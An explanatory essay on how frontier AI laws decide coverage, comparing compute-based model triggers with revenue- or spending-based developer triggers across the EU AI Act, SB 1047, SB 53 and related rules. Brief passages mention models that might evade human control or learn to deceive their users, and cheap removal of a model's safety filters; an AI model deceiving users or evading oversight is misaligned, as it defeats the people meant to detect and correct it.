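# Developer-level and model-level triggers in frontier AI laws

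## What a legal trigger does, and when duties fall due

Frontier AI laws impose duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union's rules are part of its AI Act, which also covers AI in areas such as hiring and medical devices. Three US states have passed shorter laws on frontier AI: California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315. Many of the duties are to disclose information. For instance, a large developer must publish how it assesses and manages the risk that its models contribute to a catastrophe, and must report serious incidents to the authorities.

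A frontier AI law has to specify what it covers and what triggers each duty. Coverage depends on facts about a company or something it makes. Once the law applies, the trigger for a particular duty may be a calendar date, a product launch or an accident. Coverage and timing are easy to confuse, but a law can regulate companies without applying all year round, or the reverse.

A law's *trigger* is the condition that brings a company or a model under that law. It is usually a threshold, which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) define in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more regulatory scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. In one of their examples, US labor law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping duties. They acknowledge that thresholds are crude,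 because most risks rise gradually while a threshold is a single point, and because lawmakers have to pick a quantity that someone can measure.

A *developer-level trigger* is a condition on the company. An AI law with this kind of trigger imposes duties on a company once a figure such as its revenue or yearly research spending is high enough. Similarly, a US bank with $250 billion or more in assets comes under heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, regardless of which loans or accounts make up the total.

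A *model-level trigger* is a condition on one model. American drug rules work in a similar way, since they apply first to the individual drug or drug line and only through it to the manufacturer, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. A firm with nine approved drugs must still get the tenth approved. An AI law built this way measures each model, and the company owes duties only for the models that meet the condition.

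The most common test of a model is the amount of computation used to train it. Bommasani and colleagues classify this as a measure of a model's cost and reserve "model-level" for properties such as its score on a test of hacking ability. But training computation is a property of a particular model, so a law that uses it is testing the model. Laws can also combine tests. The three American states use a model test to identify which companies are covered and then a revenue test to decide how extensive each company's duties are.

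Timing comes in three varieties, and SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, has examples of them all:

- A *release-time duty* falls due when a model goes out to users. A developer must publish a transparency report, a document describing the model and its intended uses, before or at the moment it deploys a new frontier model. In the state laws a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.
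- A *continuous duty* runs all the time or comes round on a calendar. A large developer must review its frontier AI framework, the published document on how it handles catastrophic risk, at least once a year. It must do so even in a year when it releases nothing.
- An *event duty* follows something other than a release. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

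Whether a law's trigger is developer-level or model-level does not determine when its duties fall due. California requires a transparency report at release, under a law aimed largely at companies. The EU's rules start from the model, but some of their duties fall due well before release. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the EU's computation threshold or it becomes known that the model will meet it. This can happen while the model is still in training. The company then has a continuous duty to keep its technical documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle.

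### How a model comes to exist

The timing of these duties is hard to understand without knowing roughly what happens to a model from the start of training to its retirement.

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which start out more or less random. In *pre-training*, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, which Ball and Ramakrishnan roughly describe as nearly the whole internet, and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Large runs take weeks or months and routinely fail, and engineers then restart them from a saved checkpoint. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet much use as an assistant.

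In *post-training*, the developer trains the pre-trained model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score and has its weights adjusted towards whatever scored well. The score may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. When lawmakers first used computation as a test, the standard view was that pre-training took about 99 percent of the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 percent, and that many expected the share to grow.

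Developers can put a model to *internal use* before anyone outside the company sees it, with their own staff using it to write software, run experiments or help train its successor. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer quietly using a powerful model to trade on the financial markets. Internal use is a problem for any law whose duties begin at release, because the developer may never release the model.

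The laws define *release* differently. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Providing the model to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation does not count. The EU's term is "placing on the market", which covers first making a model available in the Union through an app, a download or an API (an interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model). The Commission also includes some purely internal uses, where the model is essential to a service the company sells or affects the rights of people in the Union. A company could therefore place a model on the EU market without deploying it under California law.

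Developers usually continue training a model after release. Their updates may be small corrections or may amount to a new model under an old name, so lawmakers have to decide which updates restart the duties that apply at release. In California, any "substantially modified" version restarts them, and large developers are left to explain in their own frameworks which modifications they consider substantial.

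In *distillation*, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model gains much of the larger one's ability and costs far less to run. Its own training may have taken little computation, since most of the computation went into training the larger model. Bommasani and colleagues list distillation, along with the wider use of model-written text as training data, among the practices that make computation hard to account for.

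These stages overlap. A large developer may at any time have one model in pre-training, another in use among its staff and several on sale, with distilled versions of each in development, so a duty tied to release covers only some of that activity.

### What training compute measures

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that a developer's chips perform to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. FLOP is a count here, but descriptions of computer hardware often use the same letters for a speed, operations per second.

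The EU's line for its most capable class of models is 10^25 operations and the American states' line is 10^26. On the page these look like neighbors. The second is ten times the first. A common rule of thumb gives a sense of the distance: training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, at least in a "dense" model, where every parameter is active all the time. Suppose a developer trains on 17 trillion tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters then needs about 10^25 operations, and one with a trillion parameters needs about 10^26. In terms of machinery, ten thousand chips each performing 10^15 operations a second would reach 10^25 in just under 12 days and 10^26 in about 116. (Real chips spend much of their time below peak speed, so real runs on that many would take longer.)

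The EU also has a lower threshold. The Commission treats 10^23 operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language or turn text into images or video. It associates that figure with models of about one billion parameters trained on large datasets. Providers of such models have lighter duties, mainly on documentation and copyright.

Computation appealed to lawmakers because for some years it predicted a model's capabilities fairly well. Researchers had found regularities, known as *scaling laws*, in how models improve with more data, parameters and computation. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) recounts how these regularities allowed a rough forecast of what a model could do from its inputs. The inputs were also scarce and physical, so regulators could track who was buying them. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research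 center at Georgetown University, adds that a high enough computation threshold spares smaller developers without a separate exemption, because the largest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

Bommasani and colleagues distinguish quantities by when anyone can first know them. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it has to budget for the chips. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and the number of users only after release. A law triggered by the number of users could hardly govern how a company chooses its training data, because the company would learn that the law applied long after making that choice. The state laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company can know early in January whether it meets the revenue threshold, whatever models it is training.

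Someone other than the company should also be able to check the figure. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI law under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and many concluded that they had no obligations. Outsiders can verify training compute only if they can observe the computers or if the data center operator cooperates.

Training computation is an incomplete measure of a model's ability, because a better algorithm gets more ability from the same amount. It also leaves out how many people use the model and how much computation the model spends working through a question after release, which can raise its performance considerably. Counting training computation is also not straightforward. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a failed stretch of training twice after rerunning it, and whether the total should include computation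 spent generating artificial training data.

The statutes partly specify which computation counts toward a threshold. Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to the cumulative amount of computation used for training. The state laws count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a model's pre-training used 9 × 10^25 operations and its reinforcement learning used another 2 × 10^25, the total exceeds 10^26 even though neither stage does alone, so the model is a frontier model in all three states. It would have crossed the EU's threshold about a ninth of the way through pre-training.

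### The four laws side by side

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take their key definitions almost word for word from California's law. In all three, a *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The EU calls the responsible company the *provider*, defined as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. It calls the most capable models *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*.

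| Law | What the law tests | Who owes the duties | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on models with systemic risk | Each model: capabilities matching the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can also designate a model | The provider, for that model | August 2, 2025; fines and other enforcement from August 2, 2026; models already on the market by August 2, 2027 |
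| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 operations, then company revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same two tests as California | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same two tests as California | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | January 1, 2027; framework and outside audit from January 1, 2028 |

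## 2023 to 2024: the first rules count the computation behind each model

Lawmakers wrote the first rules for frontier AI within about two years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, before anyone had a standard test for dangerous abilities in a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology 270 days to write guidelines for such testing. But companies already measured computation, and the models that worried people most were the ones companies were about to train with more computation than ever.

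Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, set out the reasoning. They were unsure whether the next generation of models would be able to help someone acquire a weapon of mass destruction or evade human control, but they thought it likely enough to justify regulating those models in particular. They cited an estimate that the computation behind notable AI systems was growing 4.2 times a year. (At that rate it grows tenfold in about 19 months, which is the whole distance between the EU's threshold and the American one.)

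They also wanted oversight to begin before release, because tests can miss some of a model's abilities. Researchers had wide access to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for nine months before they discovered how much it helped to ask the model to "think step-by-step". A rule that applies during development has to use a quantity the developer knows by then, such as computation, which developers have to budget for in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that computation combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one figure that a company can estimate fairly easily.

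Anderljung and Korinek did not oversell the measure. They called computation a proxy for capability, and capability in turn a proxy for risk, and they expected regulators to keep refining the target. (The link between training computation and capability came under strain from late 2024, as developers found other ways to improve their models.)

### Executive Order 14110 and the quarterly reports

Biden's Executive Order 14110 started with a model's capabilities. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security (Federal Register, 2023). These tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and finding software vulnerabilities to attack. A model that fits this description meets the definition even if its developer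 adds safeguards.

Such a definition is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet. The order told the Commerce Department to define technical conditions. Until it did, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that capacity would reach 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or less than 12 days.

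Companies developing these models, or showing an intent to, had to report to the government "on an ongoing basis" about their training activities, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defense.

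The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security started with a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), and the capability definition played almost no part in the rule's trigger. A company would have to notify the bureau each quarter if it conducted "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, acquired a large enough computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The company would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions.

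The reporting duty would have continued after the training run ended. If the rule had been in force and a company had carried out one qualifying run in early 2025, then stopped, it would have had to notify the bureau by April 15, 2025, and confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing further to report. The last confirmation would have been due on January 15, 2027. The company would have owed all of these filings even if it had deleted the model without releasing it. The rule therefore used a model-level trigger to place a continuing duty on the company.

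The proposal counted the operations in a "training run". It defined training to include both pre-training and fine-tuning, but left unclear whether the two counted as one run or two. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for later reinforcement learning could therefore have argued that it had done two runs, each under the threshold.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, but it never began collecting regular reports from them under this rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the proposed rule as not finalized.

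### How the EU classifies a model

EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI Act in early December 2023, and the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Anderljung and Korinek described the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations as roughly the computation behind the most powerful models at the time. The EU was therefore aiming at models that people were already using, while the American order's threshold was higher than any model had yet reached.

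Three definitions in *Article 3* of the European Commission's official text build on one another:

- A *general-purpose AI model* displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products.
- *High-impact capabilities* are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- A *systemic risk* is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to things like public health, security and fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread at scale through whatever others build on the model.

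The generality requirement excludes some very large models. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model that can only forecast weather, which is excluded however much computation went into it. A narrow model with a dangerous specialty would be excluded for the same reason.

Article 3 also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". This exception is hard to read as covering every unreleased model, because developers would then have no obligations before release, yet the Act elsewhere provides for them to notify the Commission of some models during training. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of its large pre-training run.

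Article 51 of the EU AI Act places a model in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the computation behind it exceeds 10^25 operations, unless its provider can show otherwise. *Recital 111* in the Act's preamble, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls computation "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and includes operations used to generate synthetic training data in the total.

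#### Notice, possibly before training

*Article 52* of the European Commission's official text sets the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission. The two weeks can start when "it becomes known" that a model will meet the condition, which may be months before it does. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate total computation before starting the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks start then, and the notice could be due before training begins. If the estimate is lower, the provider has to keep tracking its actual and expected computation, since later training could take the model over the threshold.

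The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the provider arrived at it.

#### Contesting the presumption

A provider may argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks, but it bears the burden of proof. It can offer benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if the model is not finished, along with details of the model's design and data. It cannot rely on safeguards because, in the Commission's view, a model that is safe only because of them still presents systemic risks, which the provider must keep managing.

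Filing an argument does not suspend any duties. If the Commission accepts it, the provider is released from the date it hears of the decision, and it must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider's duties date back to when the model first met the condition. (Those duties include risk assessment and incident reporting.)

#### Designation by the Commission

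The Commission can also designate a model as a member of the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Its criteria include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. This route matters for efficient models. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations might match the best in the world thanks to better algorithms, and it would then meet the capability definition. But the guidelines tie the duty to notify to computation alone until the Commission adopts other measures, so the provider would not have to report the model, and the Commission would have to find and designate it.

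A provider can ask for reassessment six months after designation, if it has new reasons, and again six months after any refusal. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class, and it can designate a model whose provider failed to send a required notice.

#### A fixed number and a moving standard

High-impact capabilities are defined by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever the best models improve. The guidelines state that the standard does not refer to a fixed level of capability. The 10^25 figure, however, stays the same until someone changes it.

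The presumption applies equally to a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations in 2024 and one trained with the same number in 2027. The 2024 model would probably be near the frontier and the 2027 model well behind it, so the later model's provider would have a much better chance of rebutting the presumption. The Commission has said that it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold when it assesses a rebuttal.

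It is less clear what happens to the 2024 model as others overtake it. Article 52 lets a provider contest the presumption "with its notification", but it offers later reassessment only for models that the Commission designated using its list of criteria. It sets out no procedure for removing a model that was included through the presumption once that model is no longer advanced.

The direct remedy is to change the threshold, which Article 51 requires the Commission to do when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not reopen the AI Act itself. France and Germany were already pressing for a higher threshold in mid-2025, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis's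 *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

### SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, in late August 2024. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, whereas the federal order mostly requested information.

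The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied to a "covered model", meaning one whose training both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The two thresholds coincide when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. If prices then halved, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill, and a model would need more than 2 × 10^26 operations to be covered. Falling prices would therefore have raised the effective computation threshold without a new vote.

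Fine-tuning a covered model could create a new one if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The company that did the fine-tuning then became a developer with duties of its own. A copy with smaller changes or none, such as one combined with other software or fine-tuned with less computation, was a "covered model derivative". The original developer had to take these derivatives into account in its tests and safeguards.

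Oddly, the clause on lightly fine-tuned copies also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million, so on a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned cheaply was not a derivative. Yet cheap fine-tuning can matter a great deal. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. The bill did separately require a developer's testing procedure to address the risks of later modification.

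Once a model was covered, duties arose at several points:

- **Before training began,** the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down fully, and adopt and publish a safety and security protocol.
- **Before use or release,** it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not go ahead if the risk was unreasonable.
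- **Every year,** it had to review the protocol and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor. A senior officer also had to sign a statement of compliance for as long as the model remained in use.
- **After a safety incident,** it had 72 hours to report to the state's attorney general.

The pre-release duties also covered internal use. They applied before any use of the model other than training it, evaluating it or complying with the law, so a company whose staff wrote software with an unreleased model would already have had to meet them. The penalties depended on the model's size too. A first violation that caused or imminently threatened serious harm could bring a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and later ones up to 30 percent.

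### The veto, and what its reasons apply to

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that developers should have to adopt safety protocols, but he objected to how the bill determined which models it covered.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He named no such model and wrote only that they "may emerge". But the Biden order had already provided for that possibility by setting a threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its general one.

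This objection to using size as a proxy for danger applies to companies as much as to models. A small firm with a dangerous specialized model would escape a revenue test as easily as a computation test. Newsom later accepted both kinds of test when he signed SB 53, exactly a year after the veto (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). That law kept the 10^26 computation threshold and added the $500 million revenue threshold for its heavier duties.

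Other model-level triggers can cover models that a computation threshold misses. Designation lets a regulator cover an individual model below the threshold, although the EU can designate only general-purpose models. A direct test of dangerous capabilities could cover models of any size, but its results would come too late to trigger duties such as securing the model before training starts. SB 1047 relied heavily on those duties, so it needed a trigger that developers could apply in advance. A legislature could use computation for the early duties and capability for the later ones, but this would make the law more complicated.

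Newsom also wanted a framework that could keep pace with the technology. The bill did more to provide this than his message suggests, since it required a state agency to update the computation thresholds every year from 2027. But the agency could not change the $100 million condition, which the bill adjusted only for inflation. Lowering the computation threshold would therefore never have brought a cheap, specialized model under the bill, so the text supports his criticism on that point.

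Newsom objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection would count against any model-level trigger, even a perfect test of capability, because the same model can plan a birthday party or help run a power station. It would count against a developer-level trigger too. Someone who finds it decisive should regulate uses, and has no particular reason to prefer either trigger.

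I don't think it is decisive, though, at least for the harms that SB 1047 addressed.

The bill's standards concerned mass casualties and damage on a similar scale, and developers did not have to meet a stricter standard for everyday uses such as party planning. Anderljung and Korinek accept that regulating use, as close as possible to the harm, can deal with many problems, but they argue that some dangers call for earlier intervention, when a company decides how to develop a model and whether to release it. Theft is the clearest case, because if someone steals a model's weights during training, a regulator has no deployment to examine yet, and the thief will decide how the model is used.

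## September 2024 to July 2025: reasoning models and the proposal to regulate companies

On September 12, 2024, seventeen days before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. The model weakened the case for judging models by their training compute. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1's scores rose with more reinforcement learning and also with more time to think about each question.

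One test was a high school exam used to qualify students for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved about 12 percent of the problems. o1 solved 74 percent with one try at each, 83 percent when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 tries, and 93 percent when a scoring program chose among 1,000 tries. The improvement from 74 to 93 percent required no further training of o1. Researchers call the computation used to run a trained model *inference compute*, and none of the legal thresholds surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) accounts for it.

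OpenAI released a smaller model, o1-mini, on the same day. According to OpenAI (2024), it scored 70 percent on the exam, against 44.6 percent for the early version of o1, and cost 80 percent less. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a paper by Microsoft researchers that puts o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, but warn that the figure may be wrong. That size suggests roughly 10^25 operations of pre-training, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold.

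But o1-mini led only in some areas. It scored 60 percent on graduate-level science questions, against 73 percent for the early o1, and OpenAI attributed the gap to o1-mini's lack of broad knowledge. It also solved 28.7 percent of a set of hacking exercises, against 43 percent for the early o1. These two tests are closer than olympiad math to the dangers SB 1047 was about, which were weapons and cyberattacks. So o1-mini is weaker evidence against size-based rules than it would seem from its math score.

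OpenAI followed with o3-mini on January 31, 2025. Its math score rose with the amount of effort the user requested. According to a chart from OpenAI (2025), it roughly matched o1-mini at the low setting and o1 at the medium one, and beat both at the high setting with 83.6 percent. By that summer, nearly every other frontier company had copied the method. Training runs also kept growing. According to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10^26 operations. Developers have since used both approaches to improve their models.

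### The defense of compute thresholds

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) had made a detailed case for compute triggers four months before o1 was released. It proposed that regulators use a threshold to identify models that might be dangerous and to make companies put enough resources into finding out whether they are. It argued that the safeguards a model ultimately needs should generally be decided by testing what the model can do, because compute is too crude a guide to risk. It also argued that a compute threshold is hard to evade, since a developer that cuts its training compute to stay under the threshold will usually get a less capable model.

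They recommended counting only pre-training compute, because later training added little to the total. Apart from a small robotics model, the most it added in any case they knew of was 14 percent. They recognized that improvements after pre-training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but thought it impractical to keep remeasuring a model that many developers fine-tune repeatedly. After o1, this advice looked dated. The EU and the American states did not follow it, so their thresholds count the extra training that improved o1's scores, but not the extra thinking that also improved them.

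Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written the month after the veto, suggests ways to fix compute thresholds. A law could also count inference compute, or it could cover any model whose abilities match those of models above the threshold, as some versions of SB 1047 did. The article concedes that the second option is "a bit of a fudge". The first is difficult because a model has no single figure for inference compute. The amount o1 used depended on how many tries OpenAI was willing to pay for.

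The article mainly argues that if lawmakers dropped thresholds and relied on dangerous-capability tests alone, every startup would have to run expensive tests on models that almost certainly pose no such danger. This is a good reason to have some cheap filter, but it doesn't show that the filter has to be based on compute, since a company's spending is also fairly cheap to check.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, compared the two kinds of trigger directly. They preferred compute, combined with other measures, to any developer-level threshold. They argued that the special problems of frontier models come from the models themselves, while the companies that make them vary a great deal. They also thought compute was still a useful measure for reasoning models, because when two models have the same time to think,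 the one with more training compute tends to do better. That is most plausible for models built at about the same time with similar methods, since a newer small model can still outperform an older large one, as o3-mini did in math.

They preferred to use compute as the first filter and capability tests as the second. They also suggested ways for a model to stop being covered by the rules, for instance if it has fallen out of use or has gone months without contributing to the risk in question.

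### The California Report's four kinds of threshold

Newsom had responded to his own veto by asking a group of experts for advice. Bommasani and colleagues delivered the final version on June 17, 2025, and sorted the possible thresholds into four kinds. (Training compute counts as a cost here.)

| Kind | Possible test for AI | Parallel in another field | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | Number of employees | US employers with 10 or fewer staff are exempt from some injury records | Generic versions "generally undesirable" |
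| Cost-level | Training compute | Chemical plants that could emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year need a permit | Never alone; best as a first filter |
| Model-level | Score at finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Promising, but it is unclear which tests to trust |
| Impact-level | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly EU users face extra scrutiny | Promising, but developers may lack the data |

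The default advice was to choose a threshold that fits the law's purpose. A law meant to spare startups could use headcount or revenue, and a law meant to prevent misuse could use test results. Whatever lawmakers chose, they should be able to replace the measure later, as well as adjust the number.

The objection to developer-level thresholds was that they can miss some risky developers and cover companies that are merely large. Small organizations can build influential and risky models, and the report's example was the Chinese company DeepSeek. Even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can look small by headcount. Meanwhile, a huge company in another industry might be covered because it was trying out AI. Counting only spending on advanced AI research avoids this problem, since a supermarket chain's grocery business is then excluded. Missing small developers is harder to fix, because an organization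 that builds a powerful model cheaply will fall below the threshold on almost any measure of company size.

### Ball and Ramakrishnan's case against model triggers

Three weeks later, on July 7, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan published the fullest argument for a developer-level trigger. Ball, a policy analyst, had by then joined the White House's science and technology office, and Ramakrishnan is a law professor. They call their approach entity-based regulation. They argue that a company's characteristics should decide whether the law applies, and that the duties should concern the company's activities as a whole. These are separate claims, and some of the arguments support only one of them.

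#### Disputes over what to count

Besides failed training runs and synthetic data, the paper describes two cases in which it would be hard to decide what compute to count. First, a future model might keep learning while people use it. If all the compute used to run it then counted as training, any popular model would eventually cross the threshold, and crossing it would no longer be good evidence of ability. Second, a company might use a covered model to discover a far more efficient design, then train a new model on that design with much less compute. This raises the question of whether the law should cover the new model because a covered one helped to invent it, and whether the answer would change if human researchers did half the work.

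They accept that lawmakers can answer such questions. But they worry that states will answer them differently, leaving a model covered in one state and exempt in another, and that companies will exploit the gaps to stay just under the threshold. Regulators would then have to audit training records for little gain in safety. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lends these worries some support, since it found only two public sets of guidelines for such accounting, one of them from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

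Defenders of compute reply that most companies will not need detailed rules about what to count. Arnold and Bernardo note that developers' totals tend to differ by orders of magnitude. Heim and Koessler add that the compute in large training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a dispute over 20 percent of the total amounts to about seven weeks of growth. This seems right for disputes about failed runs, but it doesn't help with the more efficient design, where everyone may agree that the new model is below the threshold but it may be just as capable.

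#### A line that ages

The paper also objects that no research identifies 10^26 operations as the point where catastrophe becomes likely. SB 1047's supporters mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more companies that are far from the frontier, and regulators with few technical staff must divide their attention among all of them. Keeping the threshold up to date would require someone who follows the technology closely. The list of companies that spend billions on AI changes more slowly, and a legislator without technical training can keep track of it.

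#### Risks that belong to no single model

Other arguments concern what the duties cover. Rules about how a company handles its models would not stop a foreign government from stealing a powerful training technique that the company had discovered and guarded badly, then using it to build its own models. Nor would they help if the company failed to vet a new employee who then sabotaged its safety systems, or if it quietly abolished the internal body meant to notice such things.

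Models can also be more dangerous when used together. In one of the paper's examples, a company has a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data, and a much weaker model that has some. Each may be fairly safe alone. A system might also run hundreds of small models in parallel, none of them large enough to trigger the law. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* raises a similar concern about the EU AI Act, which refers to models even though the risk may be shifting to agents and larger systems.

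These examples make a strong case for duties that extend beyond individual models, but they are much weaker evidence about what should trigger those duties. A law could apply to any company that develops at least one very large model, and then require that company to vet its staff and protect its secrets.

#### The incentive not to look

The paper describes problems with triggering the law by a dangerous property itself, such as a tendency to deceive, instead of using compute as a proxy. Nobody yet agrees on how to measure such properties, and they may emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. The trigger could also discourage developers from looking for these properties, since finding one would bring them under the law. That would be harmful because the public depends on these companies' own research to learn what their models can do.

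Compute triggers do not have this flaw, because the operations add up whether or not anyone tests the model. The argument therefore counts only against a law triggered by capabilities alone. A two-stage law can mostly avoid the problem by requiring every developer above a compute threshold to test its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede in a note that it might be reasonable to regulate any developer whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous ability, provided lawmakers proceed with caution.

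They are also skeptical of regulating uses. Texas had considered a bill, HB 1709, that required impact assessments for AI systems involved in decisions about jobs, loans and other services. On their reading, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write one, because the platform's algorithm influences who sees the advertisement. Users of a model that has learned to deceive are also poorly placed to discover this, let alone correct it.

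### A billion dollars a year

The paper's sample trigger applies to any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means work to develop or train advanced models on large and varied datasets, with the express or foreseeable aim of giving them a wide range of abilities comparable to a person's. The wording is illustrative, and a legislature could pick another amount or count only spending on compute.

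Because planned spending counts, a company that spent $400 million last year and has budgeted $1.2 billion for this year is covered now, possibly before it has finished a model. A threshold based on last year's revenue would not cover a company that had no product to sell yet.

It can still be hard to tell which spending counts as research. If a company uses half of its new chips to train models and half to serve customers, it is unclear how much of their price to count. It is also unclear whether an engineer who makes the chatbot faster is doing covered work. The best reply is that a company spending $5 billion a year does not need to settle these questions, because it would exceed the threshold either way. Defenders of compute thresholds make the same argument about counting operations.

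The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI startups, wants a developer-level trigger based on revenue. a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* argues that compute and training cost fail to separate small companies from large ones, because small teams also build expensive models. A trigger based on research spending could likewise fail to separate a startup that has raised billions from a large company. This is a fault if the law aims to spare young businesses, and revenue is then a sensible test. But some of the worst risks can arise before a company earns anything from a model.

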